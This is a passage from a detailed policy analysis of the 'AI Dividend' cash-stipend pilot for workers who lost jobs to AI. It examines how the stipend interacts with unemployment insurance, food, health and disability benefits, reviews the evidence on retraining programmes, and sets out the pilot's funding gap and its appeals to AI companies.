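| Poverty line, family of four | $2,750 | 36% |
| Median US rent with utilities, 2024 | about $1,490 | 67% |
| Maximum unemployment insurance, Mississippi | $1,018 | 98% |
| Average unemployment insurance, US | $2,133 | 47% |
| Maximum unemployment insurance, Washington State | $5,235 | 19% |
| Customer service pay | about $3,570 | 28% |
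| Low-end software developer pay | about $6,650 | 15% |

The stipend therefore doesn't cover a typical rent, let alone replace a salary. Chris Hughes, a Facebook co-founder and prominent supporter of guaranteed income, has said that $500 or $1,000 a month falls far short of the cost of housing and health care (OPB, *As new tech threatens jobs, Silicon Valley promotes no-strings cash aid*, 2024). But someone who shares an apartment, lives with parents or has a working partner may be able to look for work for months longer on $1,000.

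Programmes in the San Francisco Bay Area paid a similar amount, about $1,300 a month for a year, according to Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026). That comes to $15,600, compared with $12,000 for a full year of the AI Dividend and $6,000 for half a year. Eli Tan, a reporter who followed some of the recipients, said the money went on "little things that really don't show up anywhere in economic data".

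### What unemployment insurance already provides

Unemployment insurance (UI) varies widely between states. The maximum in Mississippi is $235 a week, according to *UI benefits have not kept up with the rise in unemployment* (2026), an analysis by the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers' rights. In Washington State, benefits range from $383 to $1,208 a week for the year starting July 2026, according to the Washington Employment Security Department's *New average annual wage estimates adjust unemployment insurance and paid leave benefits*. For a laid-off programmer on the maximum benefit, the stipend would roughly double income in Mississippi but add only a fifth in Seattle.

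States also differ in how long they pay. Most offer up to 26 weeks, but Florida and Arkansas stop at 12, according to *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?* from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a research group. The U.S. Department of Labor reports that in the 12 months to July 2026, the average claimant received $492.33 a week for just under 16 weeks, and 36% of claimants used up their benefits without finding a job. Pavosevich (2023) calculated in *Benefit Adequacy and Recipiency Report* that only 27% did so in 2022.

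Most unemployed people get no UI. NELP counted 7.57 million unemployed people in February 2026 and 1.85 million on state benefits, or 24%. The figure in the planning document by Cort's team, Union of the Future Unemployed, is much higher, at 61%, because it is the share of *eligible* people who claim. New graduates, most freelancers and people who have run out of benefits are usually ineligible, and they include many of the people the pilot is meant to reach.

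According to the same document, a worker who gives up on a claim worth $400 a week for 26 weeks forgoes $10,400. That is nearly as much as a year of the stipend. For eligible recipients who haven't claimed, an afternoon's help with the forms could be worth almost as much as a place in the pilot, and would cost the organisers very little.

### How private cash affects taxes and benefits

Drexel University (2022) warns that guaranteed income can put other public support at risk, including disability benefits, food benefits, Medicaid and housing assistance, and calls this a major barrier to such programmes. The risk varies because agencies define income differently, so one may ignore a $1,000 payment while another reduces its own benefit by almost the same amount.

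**Federal income tax.** Gifts are not taxable income for the recipient. The courts treat a payment as a gift if it comes from generosity and the giver expects nothing in return. Michigan's health department treated the payments in an Ann Arbor pilot for low-income entrepreneurs and gig workers as gifts, according to the University of Michigan's *GIG A2 Common Questions* (2026). The university told recipients that their guaranteed income was an untaxed gift, but advised them to confirm this with a tax professional. It also paid people separate stipends for taking part in its research, which it told them were taxable. The AI Dividend's organisers have not published their view of the tax treatment.

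State agencies reduce unemployment insurance (UI) when a claimant earns wages, and sometimes when they receive severance or a pension. A gift is none of these, so it normally doesn't reduce UI. But claimants must also be available for work and looking for it, and an agency could question whether someone in training every day meets that test. States can approve training so that people can attend it without losing benefits, and Alabama adds five weeks of UI for people in approved courses, according to CBPP. A new private programme wouldn't be approved automatically.

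**SNAP.** The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which helps people buy food, counts most regular cash, including gifts, as income. Federal rules exempt need-based gifts from charities only up to $300 a quarter, and the AI Dividend pays $3,000 a quarter. After some deductions, benefits fall by about 30 cents for each extra dollar of income. States can exclude guaranteed income payments if they also exclude them when calculating cash welfare, so the effect on SNAP benefits depends on where a recipient lives.

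**Medicaid.** Eligibility for this public health insurance depends on taxable income for most adults under 65, so a gift doesn't count. The income limit is 138% of the poverty line in states that have expanded Medicaid. Older and disabled people often qualify under different rules, which do count gifts.

**Marketplace health subsidies.** People who buy their own insurance can get tax credits towards the premium, again based on taxable income. The income limit for a single person was $62,600 for 2026 coverage, or 400% of the poverty line, according to ObamaCare Facts' *2025 Federal Poverty Guidelines (For 2026 Coverage)*. An engineer who earned $60,000 before an autumn layoff and then received $3,000 from the pilot would keep her credits if the money were a gift. If it were taxable, her income would be $63,000 and she would lose all of them.

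**Supplemental Security Income (SSI)** supports disabled and elderly people with very little money, and it is the benefit that a stipend most easily reduces. The maximum federal payment for one person in 2026 is $994 a month. The Social Security Administration ignores the first $20 of a monthly gift and deducts the rest, so $1,000 from the pilot would cut SSI to $14. The recipient would be $20 a month better off and would have to report the money. Anyone who saved the stipend could also pass the $2,000 limit on assets and lose SSI. Social Security *Disability* Insurance, which Drexel also lists, has no means test, so a gift shouldn't reduce it.

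### Could the stipend count as pay?

Most of these results depend on the stipend counting as a gift, and the pilot's training makes that less certain. In Ann Arbor, the guaranteed income was untaxed because recipients did nothing in return for it, while the research stipends were taxable because they were payment for surveys and interviews. The AI Dividend's recipients attend meetings, work with mentors and build software. If they had to do those things to get the money, it may not count as a gift, even if the pilot calls it one.

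Practice exercises are unlikely to look like employment, but making something the organisers need might. According to Business Insider, Dean Grey is building a chatbot that helps newly unemployed people with questions about health care and benefits. The January plan by Cort's team included a very similar tool, a "layoff crisis support application", among the first internal projects. Grey may be learning a great deal, and a court would give weight to that. But if the organisation uses the chatbot and would otherwise have paid someone to write it, an official could reasonably ask whether the $1,000 is his wage. Even if a stipend for attending training is not a wage, it could be taxable, because the tax exemption for scholarships covers tuition and books for degree students but not living costs.

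The safest arrangement would be to separate the payment from the training completely. When they join, recipients would get a letter saying that the money is a gift, the training is optional and they will be paid whether or not they attend. The organisers would then have to keep to those terms and make no deductions for missed meetings. Recipients could also keep the rights to their code, which would make the projects look more like education than unpaid contracting.

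Almost everyone who isn't on SSI would be worse off if classed as a worker. SSI recipients would be better off, because Social Security deducts less for earnings than for gifts. If the $1,000 were wages, an SSI recipient with no other income would keep about $536 of their SSI benefit instead of $14.

### One household in Oregon

A hypothetical call centre worker in Oregon lives with her ten-year-old son. She earns $43,200 a year, close to the national median for customer service, and loses her job at the start of July 2026. Each month she pays $1,500 in rent and $1,400 in other costs.

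According to the State of Oregon, the state's weekly benefit is usually 1.25% of what a claimant earned in a base period of about a year, with a minimum of $211 and a maximum of $902 for claims from 28 June 2026. Her benefit is 1.25% of $43,200, which is $540 a week or $2,340 a month, and she can claim it for 26 weeks.

Her SNAP benefit takes more steps to calculate. At the rates for the year to September 2026, the state subtracts a standard $209 from her monthly income of $2,340, then a further $744, the most it allows for high housing costs, which leaves $1,387. It expects her to spend 30% of this, or $417, on food. It subtracts that from the two-person maximum of $546 and pays her the remaining $129.

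If Oregon counts the stipend as income, 30% of her remaining income exceeds $546, and her monthly SNAP benefit drops to the $24 minimum for a small household. Her total income stays just below the state's SNAP limit of about $3,525 a month for two people.

| Monthly amounts | Working | On UI | UI plus stipend | After both end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay or UI | $3,600 | $2,340 | $2,340 | $0 |
| Taxes (estimate) | −$490 | −$80 | −$80 | $0 |
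| Stipend | $0 | $0 | $1,000 | $0 |
| SNAP | $0 | $129 | $24 | $546 |
| **Total** | **$3,110** | **$2,389** | **$3,284** | **$546** |
| Rent and other costs | $2,900 | $2,900 | $2,900 | $2,900 |
| **Left over** | **$210** | **−$511** | **$384** | **−$2,354** |

The stipend reduces the recipient's food benefits by $105 a month, so she gains $895 from each $1,000. She qualified for Medicaid when her income fell to 130% of the poverty line, and she keeps it because the stipend is a gift and isn't taxable.

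If the stipend counted as pay, she would do much worse, keeping less than half of the $1,000. Oregon lets people on UI earn about a third of their weekly benefit and deducts anything above that from the benefit, so she would lose around $220 a month of UI. She would probably also owe about $200 in self-employment tax and additional state income tax, and she would still lose the $105 of SNAP. Her taxable income would be above 170% of the poverty line, so she would lose her ordinary Medicaid coverage too.

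The last two columns show a different problem. While she receives both UI and the stipend, she has slightly more money than when she was working. If the pilot pays her for six months from the layoff, both stop at almost the same time, and she is $2,354 short in the first month without them. If she had saved everything left over during those six months, she would have $2,304, enough to last about a month. She could apply for cash welfare, but a household of two would get only a few hundred dollars.

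Starting the stipend when UI ends would spread the money more evenly. She would also lose less in food benefits, at most $15 a month, because her SNAP deductions would cover nearly all of the $1,000. But she would be $511 short every month until her UI ended, and the stipend would probably disqualify her from cash welfare later. The organisers could let recipients choose when to start. This wouldn't help the first recipients who had been searching for work for more than a year, since their UI had almost certainly run out before the pilot began.

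### Choosing the form of the payment

**A flat sum or a share of lost pay.** A flat sum is easy to administer and worth most, proportionally, to people who earned least. It also covers graduates with no previous salary, who would get nothing from a payment tied to lost earnings. A payment tied to earnings suits people with commitments based on their old salary, such as a mortgage, and it is how UI already works. UI replaces less than 40% of wages nationwide, according to NELP's *Unemployment Insurance (UI) Benefit Amount Definitions*. Replacing even 40% of an $80,000 salary would cost $2,667 a month, enough for two and a half flat stipends. *Resilient by Design*, a policy proposal, separates the two purposes by pairing insurance for workers displaced by AI with a small cash benefit for everyone. The pilot pays a flat sum, unless "up to $1,000" means that amounts vary, and a flat sum seems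 right with so little money.

**Monthly payments or a lump sum.** The pilot pays monthly, which matches how people pay rent. Brookings' *Ways to help workers suffering from AI-related job losses* makes the same case for an existing tax credit, arguing that an annual payment doesn't help low earners with monthly expenses. The Oregon parent, for instance, would get a tax refund in the spring but need it in January. A lump sum is better for clearing a debt, moving to another city or buying a computer.

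A lump sum's effect on benefits is harder to predict. SNAP treats a one-off payment as savings rather than income, so in a state that doesn't limit recipients' savings, a lump sum could protect food benefits that monthly payments would reduce. But someone on SSI could lose those benefits if they received a lump sum. The University of Michigan let research participants who were owed at least five months of stipends choose between one payment and instalments of up to $100, because a lump sum might affect their benefits. The AI Dividend could offer a similar choice, perhaps with a larger first payment for people behind on rent.

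Paying each recipient for six months instead of 12 would let the pilot support twice as many people on the same budget, and six months would be long enough for someone who needs to finish a project and apply for jobs. But someone who has already searched for a year has no reason to expect success in the next six months, and someone changing occupation may need most of a year to qualify. Twelve months of payments would also make it easier to take on a lease or a course. Whichever term the organisers choose, they should fix it for each recipient at the start. A person who expects 12 payments and gets six may be worse off than one who planned for six, because she might have turned down a cheaper flat or signed up for a course she can no longer afford to finish.

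Stopping the stipend when a recipient finds work would free money for people who are still unemployed. But suppose the Oregon parent is offered her old job back in the third month. If the stipend stopped, her monthly total would fall from $3,284 to $3,110, so going back to work would cost her $174 a month even before bus fares and childcare. If it continued, she would have $4,110. Continuing would also save the organisers from monitoring people's employment and support recipients until their first pay cheque. Experiments with cash have tested how far such incentives change behaviour. The organisers haven't published their rule. A reasonable compromise would be to guarantee the first six payments and make any extension depend on still being out of work.

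### Protecting recipients

Earlier pilots have protected benefits in several ways, though SNAP and disability benefits have generally been the hardest to protect. The most complete method is a waiver or a change in the law that makes agencies ignore the payments. *Making Every Dollar Count* (Drew, 2024) describes how organisers in Illinois lobbied for a state law that protected participants' benefits. The law still left problems with SSI and WIC, a nutrition programme for mothers and young children, because both are federal. This approach suits a pilot in one city, where the organisers deal with one state government. The AI Dividend recruits far more widely, and negotiating with a dozen states for two or three people in each would take longer than the pilot itself.

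Benefits counselling is more practical. The Social Security Administration (SSA) approved the consent form for a trial that gives adults with cancer $1,000 a month for 12 months and provides counselling to those who get the money. In Connecticut, CUOC and UpTogether set out to explain the possible effects on benefits to community leaders before the leaders accepted any cash. *Benefits Cliffs in Guaranteed Income Programs* (Ruder, 2022) describes a calculator that shows which benefits a family could lose and where a programme needs a waiver or a "hold harmless" fund to compensate people whose benefits fall.

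The AI Dividend could afford such a fund. Replacing the Oregon parent's lost SNAP would take $105 a month, and if all 50 recipients lost that much, the fund would cost $5,250 a month on top of $50,000 in stipends. Replacing Medicaid or SSI would cost more, so people who depend on those programs need advice before they accept the stipend. An agency might also count the compensation as income, because it is cash. There is no public information on whether the pilot has a fund or offers counselling, although the January plan included help with UI and health insurance.

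If the organisers set the payment badly, some eligible people will turn it down. A disabled applicant may refuse $1,000 a month because she has correctly worked out that, after losing other benefits, she would be only $20 better off. The organisers would learn this only by asking people why they declined. Among people who accept, benefit losses can take longer to appear. SNAP offices may not adjust a payment until the next income report, and a state that decides the stipend counts as wages can demand repayment of unemployment insurance (UI) long after the recipient has spent it. The organisers would need to keep asking recipients about letters from benefit agencies for at least a year after the last payment.

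Hardship when the payments end is the easiest of these problems to predict. When the Ann Arbor pilot finished in December 2025, the university acknowledged that the transition might be hard and gave recipients lists of local services for food, housing and utility bills. Someone who is suddenly $2,354 a month short needs more help than that. The organisers could reduce the last few payments gradually, or start planning with each recipient three months before the end. They could also help recipients report the change to SNAP straight away, since the Oregon parent's food benefit would rise from $24 to $546 only once the state knew her income had stopped.

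## Combining cash with training and mentoring

The stipend lets recipients turn down bad jobs for some months. The organisers hope people will spend those months learning, so they pair the money with mentoring, group projects and technical training.

### What participants get besides money

Besides the morning meetings, mentoring and shared coding that Dean Grey described, What We Will's website lists peer support, interview practice, shared job leads and "body doubling", where people work alongside each other to stay on task. The group is still developing these services and intends them for its members in general, so a laid-off worker may get this help without receiving a stipend.

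Union of the Future Unemployed, the plan Cort's team sketched in January, went further, with separate tracks for people staying in tech, freelancers and people leaving tech. Those staying would build software for local governments and community groups in teams of two senior engineers and four to six juniors. If all 50 recipients were juniors, they would need between 17 and 25 senior engineers. The starting fund barely covers the stipends, so the mentors would have to volunteer or be paid from another source.

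Help with leaving tech seems to be the least developed part. "We may need to recommend other career paths in healthcare or skilled trades," Cort told Merchant, as Moneywise reported. What We Will says it gathers resources for people changing careers, which is much less than training them. The stipend would also suit some moves better than others. A nursing assistant can qualify in weeks, but a registered nurse needs at least two years. An apprentice electrician typically trains for four or five years but earns a wage throughout, so the hard part is finding an employer.

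### Dean Grey's chatbot

Cort told Business Insider that job seekers need more than video courses, and that they need "a project — ideally with real users" and AI-related experience to put on a résumé. The chatbot Grey is building for newly unemployed people fits this view, and What We Will is in touch with hundreds of laid-off workers who could try it.

The project is also harder than it sounds, because unemployment insurance rules differ from state to state and a wrong answer about a filing deadline could cost somebody weeks of benefits. To make the chatbot safe to use, Grey would have to check its answers against the official rules, find where it fails, and repeat the tests when the rules change. An employer should probably care more about that testing than about the chatbot, since AI coding tools can now produce a basic version very quickly.

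Grey said in May that the curriculum was "still developing", but he praised the structure, guidance and sense of community, which had restored some of his confidence after hundreds of failed job applications. There is no public account of whether he has since found a job, or whether anyone uses the chatbot.

### The Oracle group

About 270 former Oracle employees are in touch with the AI Dividend, far more people than it pays, so being in this group doesn't mean receiving the stipend. Oracle announced the layoffs on 31 March, after the first stipends had gone out. The organisers may have given a few of these workers a place since then, but nobody has reported it.

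The only help they are known to have received was with organising. What We Will and the Tech Workers Coalition coordinated *To: Oracle Leadership* (2026), an open letter in which the workers asked for more severance, longer health coverage, and a choice for each person of either six months of career counselling and immigration support or at least $5,000 for retraining. The letter doesn't mention the stipend. It cites more than 200 signatories and 600 people in conversation, while Bansal later put the number of signatories above 600. According to Bansal, Oracle replied that it would accept only individual letters. The workers sent those too, without result.

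A $5,000 allowance for each of 270 people would have totaled $1.35 million, more than four times the pilot's starting fund. If the campaign had worked, the allowances would have paid for far more retraining than the AI Dividend can. This helps explain why Cort's group spends so much effort on people it isn't paying.

### Why pay people while they train?

Salazar argues that learning new skills takes time, money and connections, and that people facing homelessness can't invest in any of it. A free course is of limited use to someone who has to drive for a delivery app all day to pay the rent. Figures from Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the federal programme for workers who lost jobs to imports, support his argument. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) reports that between 2001 and 2016, the median recipient's training cost $7,500 a year and the accompanying income support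 cost $15,000, about two-thirds of the total.

Cort describes a "K-shaped" market, in which demand is growing for senior engineers who know AI while junior roles disappear. Business Insider reported that SignalFire, which tracks professionals' careers, found that big technology companies hired less than half as many new graduates in 2024 as in 2019. If employers have stopped hiring people to learn on the job, applicants must get experience elsewhere, and supervised projects are a sensible substitute.

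But projects don't create vacancies. If a company has one junior job and mentoring helps Grey get it, someone else doesn't. The economist Bruno Crépon and colleagues tested for this effect in France by randomly varying how many young, educated job seekers in each of 235 areas were offered intensive help. Those who got the help were more likely to have a stable job eight months later, but partly at the expense of those who didn't, and the advantage soon faded. Fifty people are too few to affect the US labour market, but the problem would become serious if a government trained 50,000 people for the same shrinking set of junior programming jobs.

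### What retraining did for factory workers

People who lose a long-held job often earn less for years afterward. *Implications of the Impact Findings for TAA Programming*, a conference paper, cites estimated earnings losses of up to 25% for workers with more than three years in the job. One reason is that much of what they know is useful only to their old employer, as *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, a 2005 article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, explains. An engineer who has spent 15 years on one part of Oracle's code is in much the same position as a machinist who knew one plant's equipment.

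The official evaluation of TAA, published in 2012, was discouraging. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* explains that the evaluators couldn't assign help by lottery because everyone the government certified was entitled to it. So Peter Schochet and colleagues at Mathematica, a research firm, matched TAA participants with similar people who had claimed ordinary unemployment insurance. Four years later, the participants were about as likely to be working as the comparison group but earned roughly $3,300 a year less.

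However, these workers had the bad luck to finish training during the Great Recession. They had lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006, and many spent two years or more in training. The comparison group had gone back to work before the recession started. The matching may also have failed. Two people can look the same on paper even though one has much worse prospects, and that person is more likely to sign up for two years of retraining.

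Hyman got around the second problem by using differences between the Department of Labor investigators who reviewed the petitions. Each group's petition went to one investigator, and some investigators approved far more petitions than others, so two groups of workers from similar factories could get different decisions by chance. In Hyman's data, being assigned an investigator who was ten percentage points more lenient raised a group's chance of approval by about six points. Hyman used the assignment of investigators as a substitute for a lottery and followed about 300,000 workers through their earnings records.

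Hyman found a much better result than the official evaluation did. Approved workers gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers whose petitions had failed. About two-thirds of the gain came from working more and one-third from higher pay. When Hyman simply compared approved workers with rejected ones, the approved workers earned $964 a year less. The investigator comparison showed a large gain instead, which is a good reason to distrust the official evaluation's matching as well.

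Hyman's findings are less encouraging for a short programme. The yearly gain shrank until, after ten years, approved workers earned no more than the others. The gain faded only in states where training was short, and Hyman suspects that the skills people learned there eventually went out of date. TAA paid for up to three years, compared with six to 12 months for the AI Dividend. The annual return on what the government and the workers spent was between zero and 9%, although Hyman regards that as a lower limit because many approved workers never took up the training.

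The study also covers very different people. Most had worked in stand-alone factories, often in rural areas, and they had earned an average of about $27,000 a year. Less than 1% of TAA trainees learned on the job or through an apprenticeship, so the study provides almost no evidence on whether Cort is right to prefer projects over courses.

### Training for a particular industry

The best results come from programmes that choose an industry, find out what its employers need and train people for those jobs. Researchers have used lotteries to test several of these programmes, and Per Scholas, where Cort has taught, took part in two of the tests.

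In the first trial, the nonprofit Public/Private Ventures assigned 1,286 people to training or to a comparison group at three organisations, including Per Scholas in the Bronx, which trained computer technicians. Over two years, those offered training earned 18% more, or about $4,500. Nearly all of the gain came in the second year, after they had finished the course. The research organisation MDRC ran the second trial, WorkAdvance, with 2,564 people at four organisations. People offered a place at Per Scholas earned about $3,700 more in the second year than those who lost the lottery, a gain of 26%, and they were still ahead five years after joining. The choice of industry seems to matter, since there was no gain at St. Nicks Alliance in Brooklyn, which trained people for environmental clean-up work.

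Year Up has even larger effects. It gives people aged 18 to 24 six months of classes, in subjects such as IT and finance, and then a six-month internship. In a trial with 2,544 young people, those offered a place were earning 53% more than the comparison group soon after the programme ended, and most of the gain lasted for years. But the programme cost about $28,000 per person, and the companies that took interns paid much of that.

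One reason these programmes did so much better than TAA seemed to is that they chose their trainees, whereas TAA took whole factories. Per Scholas tested applicants' reading and maths, interviewed them and turned many away before the lottery. The lottery makes the comparison fair, but it measures the effect only on people who had passed the screening. Another reason is that the training led to jobs that employers were trying to fill, and staff knew those employers well enough to ring them up. The economist Lawrence Katz and colleagues, who reviewed four such trials in 2022, found that people gained mainly by moving into better-paid occupations, and less by working more. Even an entry-level IT job is a big step up for people who start on low wages, but a laid-off Oracle engineer has already worked in a well-paid occupation and has much less to gain.

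The AI Dividend resembles these programmes in its mentoring and its focus on one industry, but it doesn't seem to involve employers. Grey is building something for a nonprofit, whereas a Year Up intern spends six months under a manager who could hire them. If the organisers can improve only one part of the training, it should probably be their links with employers. The January plan already proposed introductions to companies that hire career changers.

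### When AI changes the job people train for

The Per Scholas trials enrolled people in training for IT support jobs in the 2000s and early 2010s, when companies needed more technicians every year. Chatbots now handle much of the basic technical support, so equally good training could lead to fewer jobs today.

A sensible choice of training can quickly become outdated. TAA's records show that between 2001 and 2007, participants most often trained as computer operators, office clerks, transcribing-machine operators, medical assistants and nursing aides, all of which looked like growing fields. Software has since taken over much of the work in the first three, while the two care jobs have held up well. Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs are also uncertain. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports estimates of the jobs at risk ranging from a few thousand to half of all entry-level white-collar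 jobs.

The most relevant evidence is from *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025), which uses records of federally funded job training from 2012 to 2024 to compare trainees with similar people who got only job-search help. Before 2020, training raised the earnings of people from AI-exposed occupations by about $1,000 a quarter. By 2022 to 2024, the gain was $3,000 a quarter. The paper attributes most of the increase to people moving into less exposed work, and a smaller part to courses in skills that complement AI.

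The abstract of an earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), reports that people from exposed occupations who trained for AI-intensive work gained 29% less than those who took more general training. Workers in only 25% to 40% of occupations earned more by moving towards AI. On this evidence, the pilot's advice on health care and the trades, which it has barely developed, looks more promising than its emphasis on AI engineering.

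There are three reasons not to rely too heavily on this evidence. The gains were largest when employers were desperate for staff, which is not the market entry-level applicants face in 2026. The study also relies on matching, the method that seems to have misled the evaluators of TAA. Here the error probably runs the other way and overstates the gains, since people who sign up for a course may be more determined than those who only want help with their search. Finally, most of the trainees had low incomes, so the results may not apply to better-paid workers. The median medical assistant earned about $44,000 in 2024, roughly what a customer service representative earns. A call centre worker could therefore make that move without a pay cut, and the new job might be much safer. Even a poorly paid software developer, on $80,000, would lose almost half their salary.

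The right advice depends on the recipient's background. A bootcamp graduate who has never held a programming job gives up little by leaving tech, and Grey, with his trucking experience, has more options than most. An experienced engineer with old Java skills has much more to lose, so it makes sense to try learning current tools first, which would take only a few months. The organisers could set a review date, perhaps three months in, for each recipient to look at how many interviews the new skills have led to and decide whether to continue. That would leave enough of the stipend to pay for a change of direction.

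### Does the money add anything to the training?

None of these American studies isolates the effect of combining cash with training. Hyman credits TAA's lasting gains to training more than to income support, partly because recipients showed no sign of using the money to put off looking for work. But TAA offered recipients both, and Hyman concedes that separating their effects needs more research. At Per Scholas, people did well without a $1,000 stipend, although those who couldn't afford to spend months in class may never have applied.

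The cleanest test took place in Rwanda, where the economists Craig McIntosh and Andrew Zeitlin assigned underemployed young people by lottery to job training, a cash grant, both or neither. Training increased working hours and savings. A grant that cost the same increased those as well as income and consumption. The effect of receiving both was about the sum of the separate effects, with little sign that either made the other work better.

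That counts against the claim that cash and training belong together, but it doesn't settle the matter for the AI Dividend. Many of the young Rwandans used the money to start small businesses, which required capital more than a certificate, whereas a laid-off programmer in Ohio needs an employer. The argument for pairing also depends on there being people who would skip or drop out of a course because they couldn't pay rent. If most recipients could have attended anyway, because they live with parents or have a working partner, the stipend makes their lives easier without making the training more effective.

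### Should the training be optional?

The organisers have not said publicly whether someone who leaves the training keeps the money. TAA required people to provide regular proof of enrolment to receive its extended income support. Year Up is stricter. Its students sign a contract, lose part of their stipend if they arrive late or miss work, and must leave the programme if they break the rules too often. Year Up's excellent results show that a compulsory programme can work, but not how much the rules contributed, because every student had to follow them.

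The case for making attendance compulsory is partly practical. People who have been rejected hundreds of times lose heart, and an obligation to turn up at nine can keep them going through a bad month. In a team of six, one missing programmer holds up the other five. A rule would also reassure donors who worry about paying people to do nothing.

Making services compulsory can also raise employment even when the services themselves don't help. In the mid-1990s, Kentucky used a lottery to decide which of certain unemployment claimants had to attend job-search services. The economist Dan Black and colleagues found that those who had to attend drew benefits for about two weeks less and earned over $1,000 more in the following year. Much of the effect came from people who stopped claiming soon after the letter arrived, before they had attended anything, so the services can't have helped them. The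 letter prompted people who could find work to do so sooner, which wouldn't do much for recipients who have already been searching for over a year.

Compulsory training also has to suit everyone, and the pilot's training doesn't. The organisers want to support copywriters, illustrators and call centre workers, but the sessions Grey describes are for programmers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15 of the 50 recipients would stop attending if they could. Five are caring for relatives, five have found a better course elsewhere and five have given up. An attendance rule might help the five who have given up. The other ten would either lose the stipend or have to spend their mornings at the sessions instead of caring for relatives or taking the better course.

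Requiring attendance would also make it harder for the organisers to tell whether the sessions are useful. If half the group stops coming to the morning meeting, the organisers learn that it isn't worth people's time, which they need to know with a curriculum this new. If $1,000 a month depended on attendance, people would keep coming even if the meeting didn't help them. Mentors would have to keep a register, and recipients who were struggling would have good reason to hide it from someone who could stop their rent money. An attendance rule would also weaken the argument that the stipend is a gift, with the consequences for tax and benefits that the Oregon parent faced.

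Optional training is the better choice for a pilot with one curriculum and recipients from several occupations. The organisers could still ask people who join a project to commit to it for six weeks, so that teammates can rely on them, and have someone phone any recipient who stops participating. A recipient who left the project would lose their place on the team but still receive the $1,000 the next month.

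## Raising the money: from $300,000 toward $3 million

The AI Dividend began with $300,000. Its organisers planned to distribute ten times as much in 2026 "by pushing the major AI companies to contribute", according to the opening of Merchant's article, which BIEN (2026) reprinted.

### What the money would buy

At $1,000 a month per person, the $300,000 starting fund covers 25 people for a year or 50 for six months. Three million dollars would cover 250 people for a year.

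Paying out $3 million by the end of 2026 would have taken more than 250 recipients. The organisers would have needed about 333 people from the start to make 3,000 payments between April and December. If they had promised each person a full year of payments, they would also have owed another $1 million for the first three months of 2027.

The longer the pilot stays small, the more recipients it will need later to pay out $3 million in 2026. If 50 people received every payment from April to September, the organisers would have needed 900 recipients in each of the last three months. If the pilot stayed at 50 people through November, they would need 2,600 in December alone. Unless a large donation has gone unreported, they will miss the target. Business Insider gave the period as "one year" instead of 2026, which would give them until spring, but they would still need to add hundreds of recipients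 at once. A better target would be to set aside $3 million by December, with much of it paid in 2027. At $12,000 for each new recipient, that would cover 250 people.

These sums assume that every dollar goes to recipients. Chicago came close. It paid 5,000 households $500 a month for a year, according to Fortune, or $30 million. That left about 5% of the $31.5 million the city had budgeted for everything else, but a programme that large can spread its fixed costs over thousands of people.

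The Ann Arbor pilot is closer in size to the AI Dividend. Its 100 participants received $528 a month for two years, according to the University of Michigan announcement *Payments begin for 100 low-income entrepreneurs* (Poverty Solutions, 2024). The payments came to about $1.27 million of the $1.6 million the city provided, which left about a fifth for research and running costs. Training would add to the cost. Under TAA, training took about a third of the combined spending on training and income support.

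| Share not paid to recipients | $300,000, for a year | $300,000, for six months | $3 million, for a year | $3 million, April to December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 people | 50 people | 250 people | 333 people |
| 5%, as in Chicago | 23 | 47 | 237 | 316 |
| 20%, about Ann Arbor's rate | 20 | 40 | 200 | 266 |
| One-third, TAA's training share | 16 | 33 | 166 | 222 |

The organisers haven't published their own rate. It could be low in the first year, since F4GI already has a payment system and volunteers may do much of the mentoring. A low rate would be harder to sustain as the pilot grows. At the ratio in the January plan, 250 junior programmers would need 83 to 125 senior engineers, and few organisations can find that many volunteers.

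F4GI has handled larger sums than this before, so what the pilot lacks is donors.

### Who has given so far

The organisers have not publicly said who provided the $300,000. AICV calls it "seed funding" and Business Insider calls it "initial funding", but neither report gives its source. There is no public figure for money raised since March.

If the organisers paid 25 people in March and April and 50 from May onwards, the $300,000 would have run out with the September payment. Any stipends paid in December would then depend on donations the organisers haven't announced. The money could have lasted longer if the group was smaller than the "nearly 50" people Business Insider reported, or if some people left early.

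Some coverage suggests that the pilot has much more money than this. Merchant described the $3 million as a plan, and Gizmodo called it a goal that depended on help from the big AI companies. Two months later, in May, Business Insider wrote that the initiative "will distribute $3 million". A laid-off worker who read only that article could reasonably have expected about 250 places, when the known money covered 25 for a year. De Boer was more careful in *Laid Off by AI?*, a short article for the website Gadget Review, and treated the companies' willingness to pay as the biggest uncertainty about the programme.

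### The appeal to AI companies

AICV reported at the launch that the organisers were asking major AI companies, including Anthropic, for money. The organisers haven't said publicly how much they want from each company. If four companies split the remaining $2.7 million equally, each would give $675,000.

They have two ways to press for it. One is to embarrass the companies. What We Will lists media pressure campaigns among its tactics and wants its members to try ways of applying "economic and political pressure". But in its Oracle campaign, hundreds of signatures didn't win better severance even from the company that had employed the signatories, and an AI developer has less reason to negotiate with people who never worked for it.

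The other way is to hold the companies to their own statements. For example, Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) includes "sharing AI's gains broadly" among its principles. A company that has published such a principle may find it awkward to refuse a request for $675,000, though it can reply that it is sharing the gains in some other way.

None of the companies had publicly committed money by the launch, and Business Insider's report in May named no company donor. It isn't publicly known whether any company has since given money or privately refused. Several have announced much larger sums for other work on AI and jobs.

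### What the companies have funded instead

Most of the money that AI companies have promised for research will not go directly to people who have lost work. In June 2026, Anthropic committed $200 million to research trials and programme evaluation and $150 million to fellowships, according to Fortune (2026). The $2.7 million that the AI Dividend still needs is less than 1.5% of the $200 million. Trials can pay their participants cash, so some of the research money may eventually reach workers. But researchers would choose those workers to suit a study, and the payments would end when the study did.

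The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, also favours pilots. Its *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* discusses testing new taxes, public wealth funds, and ways to give people a lasting share of economic growth through income, capital, services or jobs. SiliconSnark, a technology blog, puts the foundation's pledge for this work at $250 million. OpenAI is separately supporting policy research, including a bipartisan commission on the American workforce. It also gave a grant to the Centre for European Policy Studies for "Sharing the AI Dividend", a project on who benefits from productivity gains in Europe, which is unrelated to the pilot despite the similar name.

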